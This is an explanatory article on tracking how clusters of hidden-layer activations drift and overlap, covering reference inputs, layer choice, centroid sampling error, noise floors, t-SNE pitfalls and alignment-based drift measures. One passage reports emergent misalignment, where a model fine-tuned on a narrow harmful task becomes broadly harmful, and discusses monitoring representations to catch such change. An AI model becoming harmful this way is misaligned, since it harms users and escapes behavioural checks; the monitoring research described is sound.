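# Tracking drift and overlap of learned clusters in neural network representations

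## What clusters, drift and overlap mean inside a network

A neural network computes its answer in layers, each of which turns the list of numbers from the previous layer into a new list. The layers between the input and the answer are called hidden layers. Inputs with something in common tend to produce similar lists there, so photographs of cats form one group and photographs of dogs another. These groups move when someone trains the network further, when it receives unfamiliar inputs and, in a language model, as a conversation grows longer. Sometimes two groups that were separate begin to overlap.

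### Points, centroids and boundaries

An activation is the list of numbers that a hidden layer produces for one input. In a language model, the layer produces one activation for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A list of *p* numbers gives a location in a space of *p* dimensions, so an activation is also a point. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) writes the layers of an image classifier as a function *h* that takes an image *x* to a vector *h*(*x*) with *p* entries. In practice *p* is large, ranging from 768 to 5,120 per layer in the language models in *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026).

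Suppose a layer has only two units, so that each activation is a point on a plane. Photographs of cats land around (1, 4) and photographs of dogs around (5, 4), each within a distance of about 1 from the middle of its group. Each group is a cluster, and the average of its activations is its centroid, μ. The cluster's spread is the scatter of its points around μ. Since clusters are often longer in one direction than in another, a full description of spread requires a covariance matrix, which is the average of (*h* − μ)(*h* − μ)ᵀ over the activations *h* in the cluster. A readout, which many papers call a probe, is a simple classifier, usually linear, that takes an activation and returns a class or concept. A readout for cats and dogs might separate them with a vertical line at 3 on the horizontal axis. This line is the boundary, and it depends on the readout as well as the clusters, because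 another readout fitted to the same points could draw a slightly different line.

If further training slides both clusters three units to the right, the cats sit at (4, 4) and the dogs at (8, 4). They are as far apart as before, and a new readout would separate them just as well, but the old line at 3 now labels every cat a dog. If instead only the dogs move, to (2, 4), the clusters overlap, meaning that they occupy much of the same region and no line separates them cleanly. At least one centroid moves in both cases, but the layer loses its distinction between cats and dogs only in the second. Clusters can also overlap with both centroids fixed, if each spreads to three times its old width.

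Two concepts can also overlap by using the same directions or the same units. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) compared the sets of neurons that respond most to each of two tokens for the Python keyword "for", one used when the keyword is indented and the other when it starts a line at the margin. Early in training, the two sets shared 44% as many neurons as repeat measurements of a single set would share. Two trillion tokens later, the figure was 59%. Some sharing is normal, since networks can represent more features than they have units (superposition).

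Real clusters can be much tidier than those in the sketch. Papyan and colleagues trained image classifiers of three designs on seven datasets, and kept training them long after they stopped making errors on the training images. The spread of each class shrank towards zero, the centroids settled at equal distances from one another, and the classifiers' decisions came to match the rule of picking the class with the nearest centroid. Under that rule, the boundary between two classes lies halfway between their centroids. This result is for the last hidden layer of classifiers with equally large classes, so it can't be assumed to hold in the middle layers of a language model.

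### Four kinds of cluster

Before anyone can say that a cluster moved, someone has to say which inputs belong to it. Researchers do this in four ways.

The simplest way to define clusters is by label. The dataset records which photographs show cats, so membership stays the same from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the network's weights) to the next, and only the positions change. But a label can hide structure within a class. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, recount a case that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in chest X-rays. Many patients in the class "pneumothorax", a collapsed lung, already had a chest drain, which is the treatment. A single centroid for the class would average treated and untreated patients together.

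Concepts such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user regardless of the evidence, rarely come with labels, so researchers write contrasting pairs of texts, one that shows the concept and one that does not. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this for seven concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They recorded the activation at the last input token of each text, averaged the activations on each side to get two centroids, and subtracted one centroid from the other to get the concept direction. The separation ratio is the length of this direction after fine-tuning divided by its length before, so a value below 1 means that the centroids have moved closer together. The ratio does not measure the spread of activations around each centroid, so the two clusters may overlap more after fine-tuning even if the ratio is 1.

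Pairs can also differ in something other than the concept. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used multiple-choice questions, and the activations always separated by whether the answer letter was A or B. Clusters for the behaviours emerged only about a third of the way through the layers. Anyone who looked at an earlier layer could have found two clean clusters and tracked the answer letter instead of the behaviour.

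Automatic grouping needs no labels or pairs. The best-known method, k-means, finds *k* centroids that minimize the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centroid. Nguyen and Kornblith used a related method that starts from single points and merges them step by step. They trained image classifiers on broad categories only, then grouped the activations inside each category to see whether the finer categories would reappear. The finer categories reappeared much more clearly when the broad categories were random mixtures of unrelated things than when they were natural families.

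In their results, different training runs recovered the finer categories about equally well but grouped the images very differently. A regrouping between two networks is therefore weak evidence of a meaningful change until someone has measured the noise floor, the apparent drift that shows up when nothing of interest has changed. *Beyond Linear Concepts* takes two helpful precautions. It uses the same settings at every layer and checkpoint for HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions and can leave stray points unassigned. It also gives each token a graded membership in each cluster, so a token near a cluster's edge need not jump from one cluster to another.

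The remaining kind of cluster comes from a sparse autoencoder, a model that learns to approximate each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. An encoder computes the weights by multiplying the activation by a matrix, adding an offset and setting most of the results to zero; one common variant keeps only the *K* largest. A decoder then adds up the weighted vectors, and training makes the sum resemble the original activation. Each vector's cluster is the set of inputs that give it a nonzero weight.

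Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) prove in *SplInterp* that a sparse autoencoder generalises k-means. K-means represents each activation by one centroid, whereas a sparse autoencoder combines several vectors from a shared dictionary, so an input belongs to several clusters and the clusters overlap by design. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls the dictionary items "latents" because they may not correspond to anything the network itself uses, and it notes that the researcher chooses the dictionary's size. Budd and colleagues also cite an experiment by Heap and colleagues in which features that sparse autoencoders found in networks with random weights scored about as high on automated interpretability tests as features from trained networks. To compare checkpoints, researchers often train a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary for all of them,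 because two separately trained dictionaries could differ even if the network had not changed.

### What makes a cluster move

An activation depends on the network's weights, the input and, in a language model, the preceding text. To attribute a shift in activations to one of these factors, researchers have to keep the others fixed.

Training and fine-tuning change a network's weights. To isolate the effect of these changes, researchers run a fixed set of reference inputs through every checkpoint. Since the inputs are identical, any movement beyond the noise floor comes from the weights. To attribute the movement to a particular part of the training data, researchers also need a matched control, a second run that is the same except that it leaves out that part. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measures how far the activations of named entities move and,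 separately, how much their positions change relative to one another. If the activations all move together, the second measure stays low. Ordinary fine-tuning raised both measures, so the activations were changing their arrangement as well as shifting together.

In deployment, the weights usually stay frozen while the inputs change. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the new scanner's images may land in a different part of activation space from the old scanner's. The centroid of the incoming images then moves, even though each old image still maps to the same point. Comparing activations on fixed reference inputs cannot detect this shift, because frozen weights produce the same activations for them every time.

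A conversation can change a model's activations for a question even when the weights and the question stay the same. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a readout that separates factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They then replayed a conversation about machine consciousness to Gemma 3, one of Google's language models. For questions on that topic, the factual answers crossed to the non-factual side of the readout, while answers to general science questions stayed roughly where they were. This could count as a change of input, since the earlier conversation is part of what the model receives. It deserves separate treatment because the same question with the same answer changes sides within a few turns, and a check on the question alone would miss the change.

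### Two senses of "drift"

The word "drift" reached this subject from several fields, and they do not agree on what it means.

In neuroscience, the idea of representational drift came from recordings of living brains. Optical imaging let researchers follow the same neurons for weeks or months, and they found that individual neurons gradually changed their responses to a familiar place or smell while the animal behaved as before. *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) lists such findings for the hippocampus and for the parietal, olfactory and visual cortex, along with cases of stability over weeks in the motor cortex of mice and the forebrain of the zebra finch. In *Learning continually with representational drift*, van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025) give the clearest definition, which is that the representation of a task changes while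 performance on the task does not. In their notation, the inputs *x* and outputs *y* stay the same, while the weights *W* and the representation *h* in some layer change. If performance rises or falls, they call the change learning or forgetting. They count fluctuations that return to where they started as noise.

Continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another, uses "drift" in nearly the opposite sense. Its central problem is catastrophic forgetting, a steep fall in performance on old tasks after training on new ones. In *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*, Yu, Twardowski and colleagues (2020) store the centroid of each class and assign each new image to the class with the nearest centroid. When later training moves the classes, they call the gap between a class's true centroid and its stored one "semantic drift". This gap usually lowers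 accuracy, which the neuroscientists' definition of drift excludes. *Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) also applies the term to changes in variance. In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), drift is the distance between the centroids of a fine-tuned model and its base model on the same prompts, whether or not behaviour changes.

People who monitor deployed classifiers often use "drift" to mean that the incoming data or the correct answers have changed. Wilam explicitly excludes data drift and drift in a concept's meaning, and uses the term as neuroscientists do. Wilam applies it to a language model whose neurons for Python constructs kept changing after its performance on those constructs had levelled off.

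From here on, drift means any change over time in the activations that represent the same inputs or concept. Behaviour-preserving drift is the stricter sense used in neuroscience, where the activations change but behaviour does not. Input shift means that only the inputs change.

The broad sense is more practical in that researchers can measure drift before knowing what happened to behaviour. The strict sense also depends on how much change in performance they are willing to ignore. Elcock and colleagues treated behaviour as unchanged when a statistical test placed the difference within five percentage points. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked examples, 32 of their 60 combinations of model and measure passed, 18 had shifted and 10 were undecided. With a narrower margin, some of the 32 would probably fail, and their drift would be classed as learning or forgetting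 instead of behaviour-preserving, even though the networks themselves would be the same.

### Why people measure it

One reason is to find out what forgetting consists of. A network may lose the distinction between two old classes, or it may keep them distinct but move both, as when the cats and dogs slid to the right together. *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation* (2024) compared nearest-centroid classifiers using old and corrected centroids, and attributed a significant part of forgetting to outdated centroids. That part can be recovered without retraining the network if the classes' new positions can be worked out.

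Stored readouts have the same weakness. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly, and lets the weights drift at random among settings that all compute the same function. The network's outputs never changed, but a linear readout fitted at the start rapidly lost accuracy. A company that fits a readout to detect harmful requests and then updates its model should therefore retest the readout, even if the model seems to behave as before.

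The most ambitious reason to track drift and overlap is to detect a change in a model before it appears in the outputs. Behavioural tests cover only what someone thought to test, and fine-tuning can have effects well outside its subject. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task becomes harmful much more broadly. Elcock and colleagues recommend monitoring internal representations during fine-tuning, and their results give this some support. Across their seven concepts, the correlation between the change in separation and the change in behaviour ranged from 0.57 to 0.95 in absolute value. But they compared the two at the same checkpoints, so the results don't show whether the activations change first. They also found that during supervised fine-tuning the activations kept moving away from their starting point while some behaviours partly recovered, so a monitor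 that tracked only distance would have shown a steadily worsening problem.

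## Choosing the inputs, layers and clusters, and measuring the noise

A drift measurement compares a network before and after a change, and most of its design choices should come before the change. Someone who makes them after training can unintentionally pick the layer or grouping in which the movement looks largest. A sensible order is to fix the reference inputs, choose a layer and token position, define the clusters, save a baseline and then measure the noise floor.

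### Reference inputs

The reference inputs determine which movements a researcher can see. If fine-tuning changes how a model represents medical questions, the activations for a set of film reviews may barely move. A broad set of ordinary text reveals more kinds of change, while a narrow set built around one concept gives a more precise centroid for that concept. With both, a researcher can check whether the concept moved more than everything else. Neither set should appear in the training data, because a network can memorise inputs it has trained on, which alone may move their activations.

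Two sets of inputs meant to show the same concept can give different results. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) cites work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which different datasets gave concept directions with low cosine similarity, a measure that is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If a second draw of inputs changes the result, that is therefore a sign of a poor reference set. *HOLE* (2025) repeated a cluster analysis of two layers over ten draws. In all ten, the classes were poorly separated at layer 9 and formed compact clusters at layer 11, so the difference between the layers did not depend on the draw.

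*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives a rough guide to how many examples to use. For each of 36 datasets, it computed a concept direction from 500 pairs of texts and compared it with directions from smaller subsets of those pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures somewhat overstate how stable the directions are, because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs. Directions from two separate samples of 150 pairs would be less similar.

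Related examples also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used a dataset of questions with about seven true or false answers each. They kept all the answers to a question together in either the fitting set or the test set, and they warn that confidence intervals computed as if the answers were independent are too narrow.

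### Layer and token position

One way to choose a layer is to fit a readout at each layer and keep the one whose readout best separates held-out examples. Sadeghi and Becker did this at ten depths in three language models, LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma, for three concepts, including truthfulness and sentiment. Their score was the probability that a randomly chosen example with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. An eighth of the way through the network, the scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.92. From three eighths onwards, the score for any one model and concept varied by at most 0.04 across depths. This method can therefore rule out the early layers, but it hardly helps to choose among the rest.

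Another way to choose a layer is to add the concept direction to the activations (steering) and keep the layer where this changes the output most. The two criteria can give very different results. In a 32-layer LLaMA model, steering towards truthful answers worked best at layer 10 and had almost no effect at layer 28, even though the separation score there was still 0.94. For sentiment in the same model, steering had the strongest effect at layer 28, out of the ten layers tested.

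In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found a similar gap in a smaller Gemma model. A trained readout was more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering at the early layers did nothing. Billa argues that steering works only where the concept direction lines up with the model's own final step, which turns activations into words. To find such layers, Billa applied that final step to the activations of each earlier layer and counted how often it produced the right word. Steering at the layer with the highest count gave at least 99.7% of the best possible effect for four of five families of facts, but only 0.1% for the fifth, geography. The method requires no training, but Billa tested it mainly on answers one token long.

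The best layer for reading out a property is sometimes close to the best layer for steering it. In tests on speech models, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found that for the speaker's age in HuBERT, readout worked best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12, and the correlation between readout and steering performance across layers was 0.64. For the speaker's sex or gender in Whisper, the best layers were 9 for readout and 23 for steering, and the correlation was close to zero.

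The choice of layer should therefore depend on the question. Checking whether a stored readout will still work after an update requires measuring the layer it reads. For changes in behaviour, a layer where steering works is probably a better choice, because movement along a direction that has no effect on the output is less likely to matter.

A third option is to record several layers. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a language model at a single layer and saw no change in its behaviour. Readouts at later layers showed that the effect had disappeared within a few layers, whereas steering over a range of layers affected the output. Later layers might cancel drift in the same way, which a record of one layer would not show. With 32 layers, though, one may show a large movement by chance. Choosing the layer on half of the reference inputs and reporting the result on the other half guards against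 this.

In a language model, researchers also have to choose which token's activation to use. The last token is the usual choice because, in most such models, it is the only one whose activation can draw on the whole text. The alternatives are to average over the tokens or score every token and keep the maximum. When Sadeghi and Becker compared the three, the maximum was worse in all six combinations of model and concept, by up to 0.10. Averaging was slightly worse for truthfulness and slightly better for sentiment, though the gains were not statistically significant. They suggest that sentiment is spread over a whole review. Their test of the maximum used a direction fitted only to last tokens, so a direction fitted to all tokens might do better.

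At a badly chosen layer or position, held-out separation may be close to chance, or it may be excellent only because the clusters track a surface feature instead of the concept, as with the answer letters A and B in the Llama 2 experiments. To catch the second problem, researchers can swap the letters, or whatever surface feature they suspect, and see whether the clusters follow the feature or the concept.

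### How training shapes the clusters

All four ways of defining clusters assume that the network has formed groups worth tracking. Nguyen and Kornblith studied what affects whether such groups form. In their image classifiers, readout accuracy rose almost steadily with depth, but the match between automatically found clusters and the finer categories within the broad training categories did not. This match peaked at the first of the fully connected layers near the end of VGG-16, and at the end of ResNet-50. Vision transformers gave worse clusters than ResNet-50.

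Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a learned mean and spread, moved VGG-16's best layer earlier without improving the best match. The loss function, which training minimises, mattered mostly in the last few layers, where squared error gave worse clusters than the standard cross-entropy. So a layer that works well for one network may be a poor choice for another with the same number of layers.

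The match also fluctuated substantially during training in most of their runs. A baseline from a single checkpoint could be unusually high or low, so it is safer to save several neighbouring checkpoints. By contrast, *HEX* (2024) found that in networks that learned from images without labels, both broad and fine categories became steadily easier to tell apart over training. Some movement of clusters is therefore part of ordinary learning.

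Later work on normalisation is more favourable to it, but the comparison is less well controlled. Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025), in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, trained two image classifiers with and without batch normalisation, using four random seeds for each version. Batch normalisation generally made the images of each class form tighter and better separated clusters, except in two late layers of VGG-16. But the VGG-16 networks with batch normalisation also trained at ten times the learning rate and reached 86% accuracy on new images, against 79% for those without. Either difference could explain some of the improvement in the clusters.

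### Fixing the clusters and saving the baseline

Automatic grouping requires researchers to choose the number of clusters. Potgieter and colleagues tried every number from 2 to 15 and kept the one with the lowest Davies-Bouldin index, which compares the spread of clusters with the distance between them. This procedure gave ten clusters, the number of classes in the data, only in the final layers. Nguyen and Kornblith allowed up to ten times as many clusters as there were known subcategories, in case the images had finer structure. Whichever rule they use, researchers should set the number once, at the baseline, and keep it fixed. If the number changes between checkpoints, clusters can appear to split or merge even when the activations have hardly moved.

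K-means can also produce different clusters from different starting points. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) refitted four clusters from 50 random starts and matched each result to the original clusters. It then checked which cluster contained most of the data from a second model, and found the same one in 42 of the 50 fits. A researcher who ran k-means only once would not have seen this variation.

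Once the inputs, layers and clusters are fixed, the next step is to save the baseline: the checkpoint, the activation of every reference input, the cluster assignments and the fitted readouts. Centroids alone are not enough to calculate a cluster's spread later, or to compare an input's activation with its activation at a later checkpoint. The full activations take up little space, about 16 megabytes for one thousand activations of 4,096 numbers each.

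The spread is essential because raw distances have no common scale. In Sadeghi and Becker's models, the average variance per dimension within a class was about 0.01 in LLaMA and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so a movement of length 10 would be enormous in LLaMA and negligible in Gemma. Nguyen and Kornblith divided each activation by its length before clustering, which improved their clusters. This division also hides any change in length, so it is best to save the unscaled activations and rescale copies.

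### The sampling error of a centroid

A centroid calculated from a sample is only an estimate, and in a space with thousands of dimensions the error can be surprisingly large. Suppose a cluster has true mean μ and covariance matrix *C*, and a researcher averages *n* independent activations *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ to get an estimate *m*. The error is

*m* − μ = (1/*n*) [(*h*₁ − μ) + … + (*h*ₙ − μ)].

Its squared length contains the product of every pair of terms in the brackets, all divided by *n*². The products of two different terms average to zero, because the activations are independent. The remaining *n* terms are the squared lengths ‖*h*ᵢ − μ‖², and each has an expected value equal to trace(*C*), the sum of the variances in all dimensions. Therefore

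E‖*m* − μ‖² = *n* · trace(*C*)/*n*² = trace(*C*)/*n*.

In a layer with 4,096 dimensions and a variance of 1 in each, a centroid estimated from 100 examples has an expected squared error of 4,096/100 = 40.96, so it lies about 6.4 from the true centroid. If the researcher runs 100 new examples through the unchanged model, the second centroid has an independent error of the same expected size. The expected squared distance between the two estimates is therefore 81.92, which puts them about 9.05 apart.

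So the cluster appears to have moved by about 9 even though the model hasn't changed. If the dimensions are independent and normally distributed, repeated draws give distances that typically differ from 9.05 by only about 0.1, so repeating the measurement makes the false drift look more convincing. If the cluster truly moved by 3, the expected squared distance would rise only to 81.92 + 9 = 90.92, and the apparent movement to about 9.5. Subtracting the expected squared error, 81.92, from the measured squared distance corrects for this on average. Collecting more data also helps, but halving the false distance takes four times as many examples.

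Wenkmann and Garreau tested the formula on networks for images, tables, text, and images combined with text. They computed concept directions from a fixed set of concept examples and *N* random comparison examples, with *N* between 10 and 300. The variance of the directions fell roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, which matches the formula. When both groups are random samples, as in most contrasts between two concepts, their errors add.

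The same experiments also measured the share of images in a class for which moving along the concept direction would raise the class's score. In most settings, the variance of this share stopped falling as *N* grew. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to images whose effect is so close to zero that a tiny change in the direction flips its sign. Counts of how many inputs cross a boundary could have the same problem, and their advice for such counts would be to average several runs with separate samples.

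Running the same inputs through both checkpoints removes the sampling error. If *h*(*x*) is the activation at the first checkpoint and *h*′(*x*) is the activation at the second, the difference between the two centroids is the average of *h*′(*x*ᵢ) − *h*(*x*ᵢ) over the inputs. If the model has not changed and is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same activation, every term is zero and so is the measured drift. The inputs may still be an imperfect sample of the concept, but both centroids are computed from the same sample.

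When the model has changed, the measured movement has some sampling error, because another sample of inputs might have moved differently. The expected squared size of this error is trace(*D*)/*n*, where *D* is the covariance of the individual movements. The movements usually vary much less than the activations. If their variance is 0.01 per dimension in the example above, the root-mean-square error is about 0.64, compared with 9.05 for separate samples.

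### Measuring the rest of the noise

Pairing the inputs removes one source of noise, and the others need their own controls. The easiest control is to run the baseline checkpoint twice. Any difference between the runs comes from the computation itself, such as rounding or dropout (a training technique that switches off random units) that someone forgot to disable.

A permutation test checks whether the measured drift depends on the choice of inputs. For each input, the researcher flips a coin to decide whether to swap its "before" and "after" activations, then recalculates the distance between the centroids. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the distance tends to be when the labels are random. If few of the shuffled distances reach the real one, the inputs probably moved in a shared direction and the result probably doesn't depend on a handful of them. But with enough inputs,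 the test will detect even a trivial movement, and it can't show whether another training run would have produced the same movement.

The shuffling must also preserve any dependence in the data. Billa found a correlation of 0.777 between the word-counting score and the strength of steering, across 26 layers and five families of facts. None of 10,000 shuffles within families produced one as high. But neighbouring layers resemble each other, and shuffling destroys that resemblance, so the test overstates the result's significance. Billa acknowledges this and reports that the correlation falls to 0.507 after controlling for depth, which removes a steady trend across layers but not every similarity between neighbours. The same problem arises with successive checkpoints of one training run. It also arises with several answers to one question, which should be shuffled as a block.

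Repeated training measures the variation due to the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and, in a network trained from scratch, the initial weights. Potgieter and colleagues left the first five layers of VGG-16 out of their cluster results partly because those layers were unstable across four seeds. Nguyen and Kornblith found poor agreement between seeds, but it improved in the later layers when each broad category was a random mixture of subcategories. The groups also matched the true subcategories best in those layers.

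Networks trained from scratch do not share a coordinate system, so the distance between matching centroids in two networks means little. Researchers can instead compare quantities measured within each network, such as the separation between two classes. Fine-tuning runs that start from the same checkpoint are easier to compare directly. Learned dictionaries also need to be trained more than once.

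A movement that appears with every seed may still be a side effect of training in general. A matched control isolates the part that comes from the content of the training data. If the concern is that fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model harmful, the control is the same starting checkpoint fine-tuned on secure code, with examples of similar length and the same number of steps and learning rate. The evidence is the difference between the two movements, and each version needs several seeds. With three runs of each, a one-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 0.05, because there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs into two groups of three. With four runs of each, there are 70 ways, and the minimum is about 0.014.

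A control also helps show whether the movement has anything to do with the concept. Sadeghi and Becker compared steering towards "I don't know" with steering in random directions that disturbed unrelated text equally. For drift, the equivalent is to shuffle the concept labels, compute a direction from the shuffled data, and check whether the activations moved as far along it as along the real concept direction.

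### Why two-dimensional plots are not measurements

Papers often show clusters in a two-dimensional plot made with t-SNE or UMAP, which try to keep each point close to its neighbours in the original space. The distances in two such plots cannot be used to describe how the clusters moved between them.

Adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change the plots t-SNE can produce, even though it can make the original clusters barely distinct relative to their spread. t-SNE turns the squared distance *d*ᵢⱼ² between points *i* and *j* into a neighbour weight, exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²), and divides it by the sum of the weights from *i* to all other points. The added constant shrinks every weight from *i* by the same factor, which the division cancels. t-SNE then arranges the points in the plane so that their neighbour weights there match the normalised weights.

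In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) measure separation with the silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for barely separated ones. They prove that a t-SNE plot with a perfect score can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0. They also prove that two datasets whose squared distances differ by no more than 1% can produce completely different plots. In one experiment, adding a single point at the mean of the data destroyed two clearly visible clusters.

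Clusters that barely overlap can still have a low silhouette score. If two clusters in the 4,096-dimensional example have centroids 10 apart, typical distances are about 90.5 within a cluster and 91.1 between clusters, so the silhouette score is below 0.01. Yet a boundary halfway between the centroids is five standard deviations from each and would separate the clusters almost perfectly. A plot with two islands would correctly show two groups, but it would be useless for judging whether the gap had shrunk from 10 to 8.

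UMAP has similar limits to t-SNE. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns that the positions and sizes of clusters in both kinds of plot need not match those in the original space. *EmbedOR* (2025) found that both methods, especially UMAP, broke up a continuous path of developing brain cells into separate pieces. A cluster that drifts gradually over many checkpoints could likewise seem to jump.

The plots are still useful for exploration, such as spotting mislabelled inputs or an unexpected subgroup like the patients with chest drains. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) recommends using them only for exploration and communication, and doing clustering and classification in more dimensions. If two clusters appear to have merged in a plot, researchers can check by measuring their separation in the original activations and comparing it with the noise floor.

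## Measuring how cluster centres and boundaries move

Once the reference inputs, clusters and noise floor are in place, a researcher can choose among several measures of movement. The measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same change, because each is unaffected by some kinds of movement. It helps to try them on clusters simple enough to work out by hand.

### A rotation and a contraction

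A layer with two units might have two clusters of equal size, A with its centroid at (2, 0) and B with its centroid at (−2, 0). Both are normally distributed, with a variance of 1 in every direction. The best boundary is the vertical axis, which lies two standard deviations from each centroid. A readout with this boundary labels 97.7% of inputs correctly.

Suppose further training rotates the whole layer by a quarter turn, which puts A at (0, 2) and B at (0, −2). The old boundary now cuts both clusters in half, so the old readout's accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance level. A readout refitted to the new activations has its boundary along the horizontal axis and is again 97.7% accurate.

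Suppose instead that training moves the clusters towards each other without changing their shape, so that their centroids are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The vertical axis is still the best boundary, but it is now only one standard deviation from each centroid. Accuracy therefore falls to 84.1%, the highest that any readout of this layer, linear or nonlinear, can achieve.

The old readout stops working after the rotation, even though the rotation loses no information. The contraction does lose information, but no other readout would do better than the old one.

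### Displacement, raw and scaled

The simplest measure is the distance between the old centroid *m* and the new centroid *m*′, ‖*m*′ − *m*‖. The rotation moves each centroid by √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83, and the contraction moves each by 1. By this measure, the rotation is almost three times as large as the contraction, even though only the contraction loses information.

Raw displacement also doesn't measure changes in a cluster's spread. If the centroids stay at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) while the standard deviation doubles, the displacement is zero but accuracy falls to 84.1%, just as in the contraction. The displacement is also zero if half the inputs in a cluster move left and the other half move the same distance right. The average distance that individual inputs move, the mean of ‖*h*′(*x*) − *h*(*x*)‖, would show this movement.

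Raw distances mean little without a scale, as the huge difference in variance between LLaMA and Gemma showed. The Mahalanobis distance supplies one by dividing the displacement by the cluster's spread in the direction of movement:

*d* = √[(*m*′ − *m*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*m*′ − *m*)],

where *C* is the covariance matrix within the cluster at the baseline. In the example *C* is the identity matrix, so the results are still 2.83 and 1. If the cluster had a standard deviation of 10 along the vertical axis, a movement of 1 in that direction would count as only 0.1. Measuring the activations in different units has no effect on the result, provided both checkpoints use the same units. But because *C* comes from the baseline, the measure still ignores any later change in spread. It also needs a lot of data. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, an estimate of *C* from fewer than 4,096 examples has no inverse.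 One remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of *C*. Another is to divide by the average standard deviation per dimension, which gives a common scale but treats all directions alike.

Cosine change measures how far a centroid has turned, as seen from the origin:

1 − (*m* · *m*′) / (‖*m*‖ ‖*m*′‖).

In *Stable-Drift*, Theofilou, Thota and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to individual images. They trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 in CT scans from one hospital and fine-tuned a copy on scans from another. To decide which images from the first hospital to replay in a new round of training, they calculated the cosine change in each image's representation, averaged over the last two layers. They preferred cosine to Euclidean distance because they expected a representation's direction to depend on the image's meaning, while its length might reflect unrelated things such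 as the model's confidence.

In the two-cluster example, this choice hides the harmful change. The centroids' cosine change is 1 for the rotation and 0 for the contraction, which shortens both centroids without turning them. The result also depends on the origin. If both clusters sat 20 units further to the right, the same quarter turn about their midpoint would take A from (22, 0) to (20, 2), and its cosine change would be 0.005 instead of 1. Subtracting the mean of all reference activations first removes this dependence on the origin.

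### Removing rotations

Whether a rotation should count as drift depends on what uses the activations. A rotation can ruin a stored readout, whose weights are fixed, but training can rotate the next layer's weights to compensate, leaving the network's outputs unchanged. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) generalise this in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, where two representations can be equivalent for a system that can transform them flexibly but differ for one that can apply only limited transformations. On this view, a measure should discount any change that the system using the activations can undo.

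Orthogonal Procrustes alignment discounts rotations and reflections. Let *X* be a matrix with one row for each reference input, holding its activation at the baseline, and let *Y* hold the activations of the same inputs at the later checkpoint. After subtracting the mean row from each matrix, the researcher looks for the orthogonal matrix *Q* (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that minimises the sum of squared differences between *XQ* and *Y*. This sum is

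‖*XQ* − *Y*‖² = ‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2 trace(*Q*ᵀ*X*ᵀ*Y*).

Only the last term depends on *Q*, so the best *Q* is the one that maximises the trace. The singular value decomposition of *X*ᵀ*Y* is *USV*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* are orthogonal and *S* is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace then equals trace(*ZS*), with *Z* = *V*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*U*. Since *Z* is orthogonal, none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when *Z* is the identity matrix. This gives *Q* = *UV*ᵀ.

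The displacement after alignment is ‖*m*′ − *mQ*‖, where the centroids are row vectors measured from the overall means. It is 0 for the rotation, because *Q* reproduces the quarter turn. For the contraction, the best *Q* moves nothing, so the displacement is still 1. Subtracting the means also removes any shift that all inputs share, such as the cats and dogs all moving three units to the right.

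Alignment can remove real movement, because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters and can overfit a few hundred inputs. Researchers can guard against this by fitting *Q* on half of the reference inputs and measuring displacement on the other half. They should also fit it to a broad set of inputs, not just the clusters under study. Even then, if one cluster moves a long way, the best-fitting rotation may turn all the others slightly to reduce the total error, which makes them appear to have moved.

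### Distances between centroids

A matrix of the distances between centroids gives similar protection without fitting a rotation. Its entries are *D*ᵢⱼ = ‖*m*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ‖, and the relative change is ‖*D*′ − *D*‖ / ‖*D*‖, where the length of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the example, the distance between A and B stays at 4 after the rotation and falls from 4 to 2 after the contraction, a relative change of 0.5. Elcock and colleagues' separation ratio compares a single entry of this matrix before and after fine-tuning. With ten classes, the matrix has 45 distinct distances, which show whether each pair has moved closer together.

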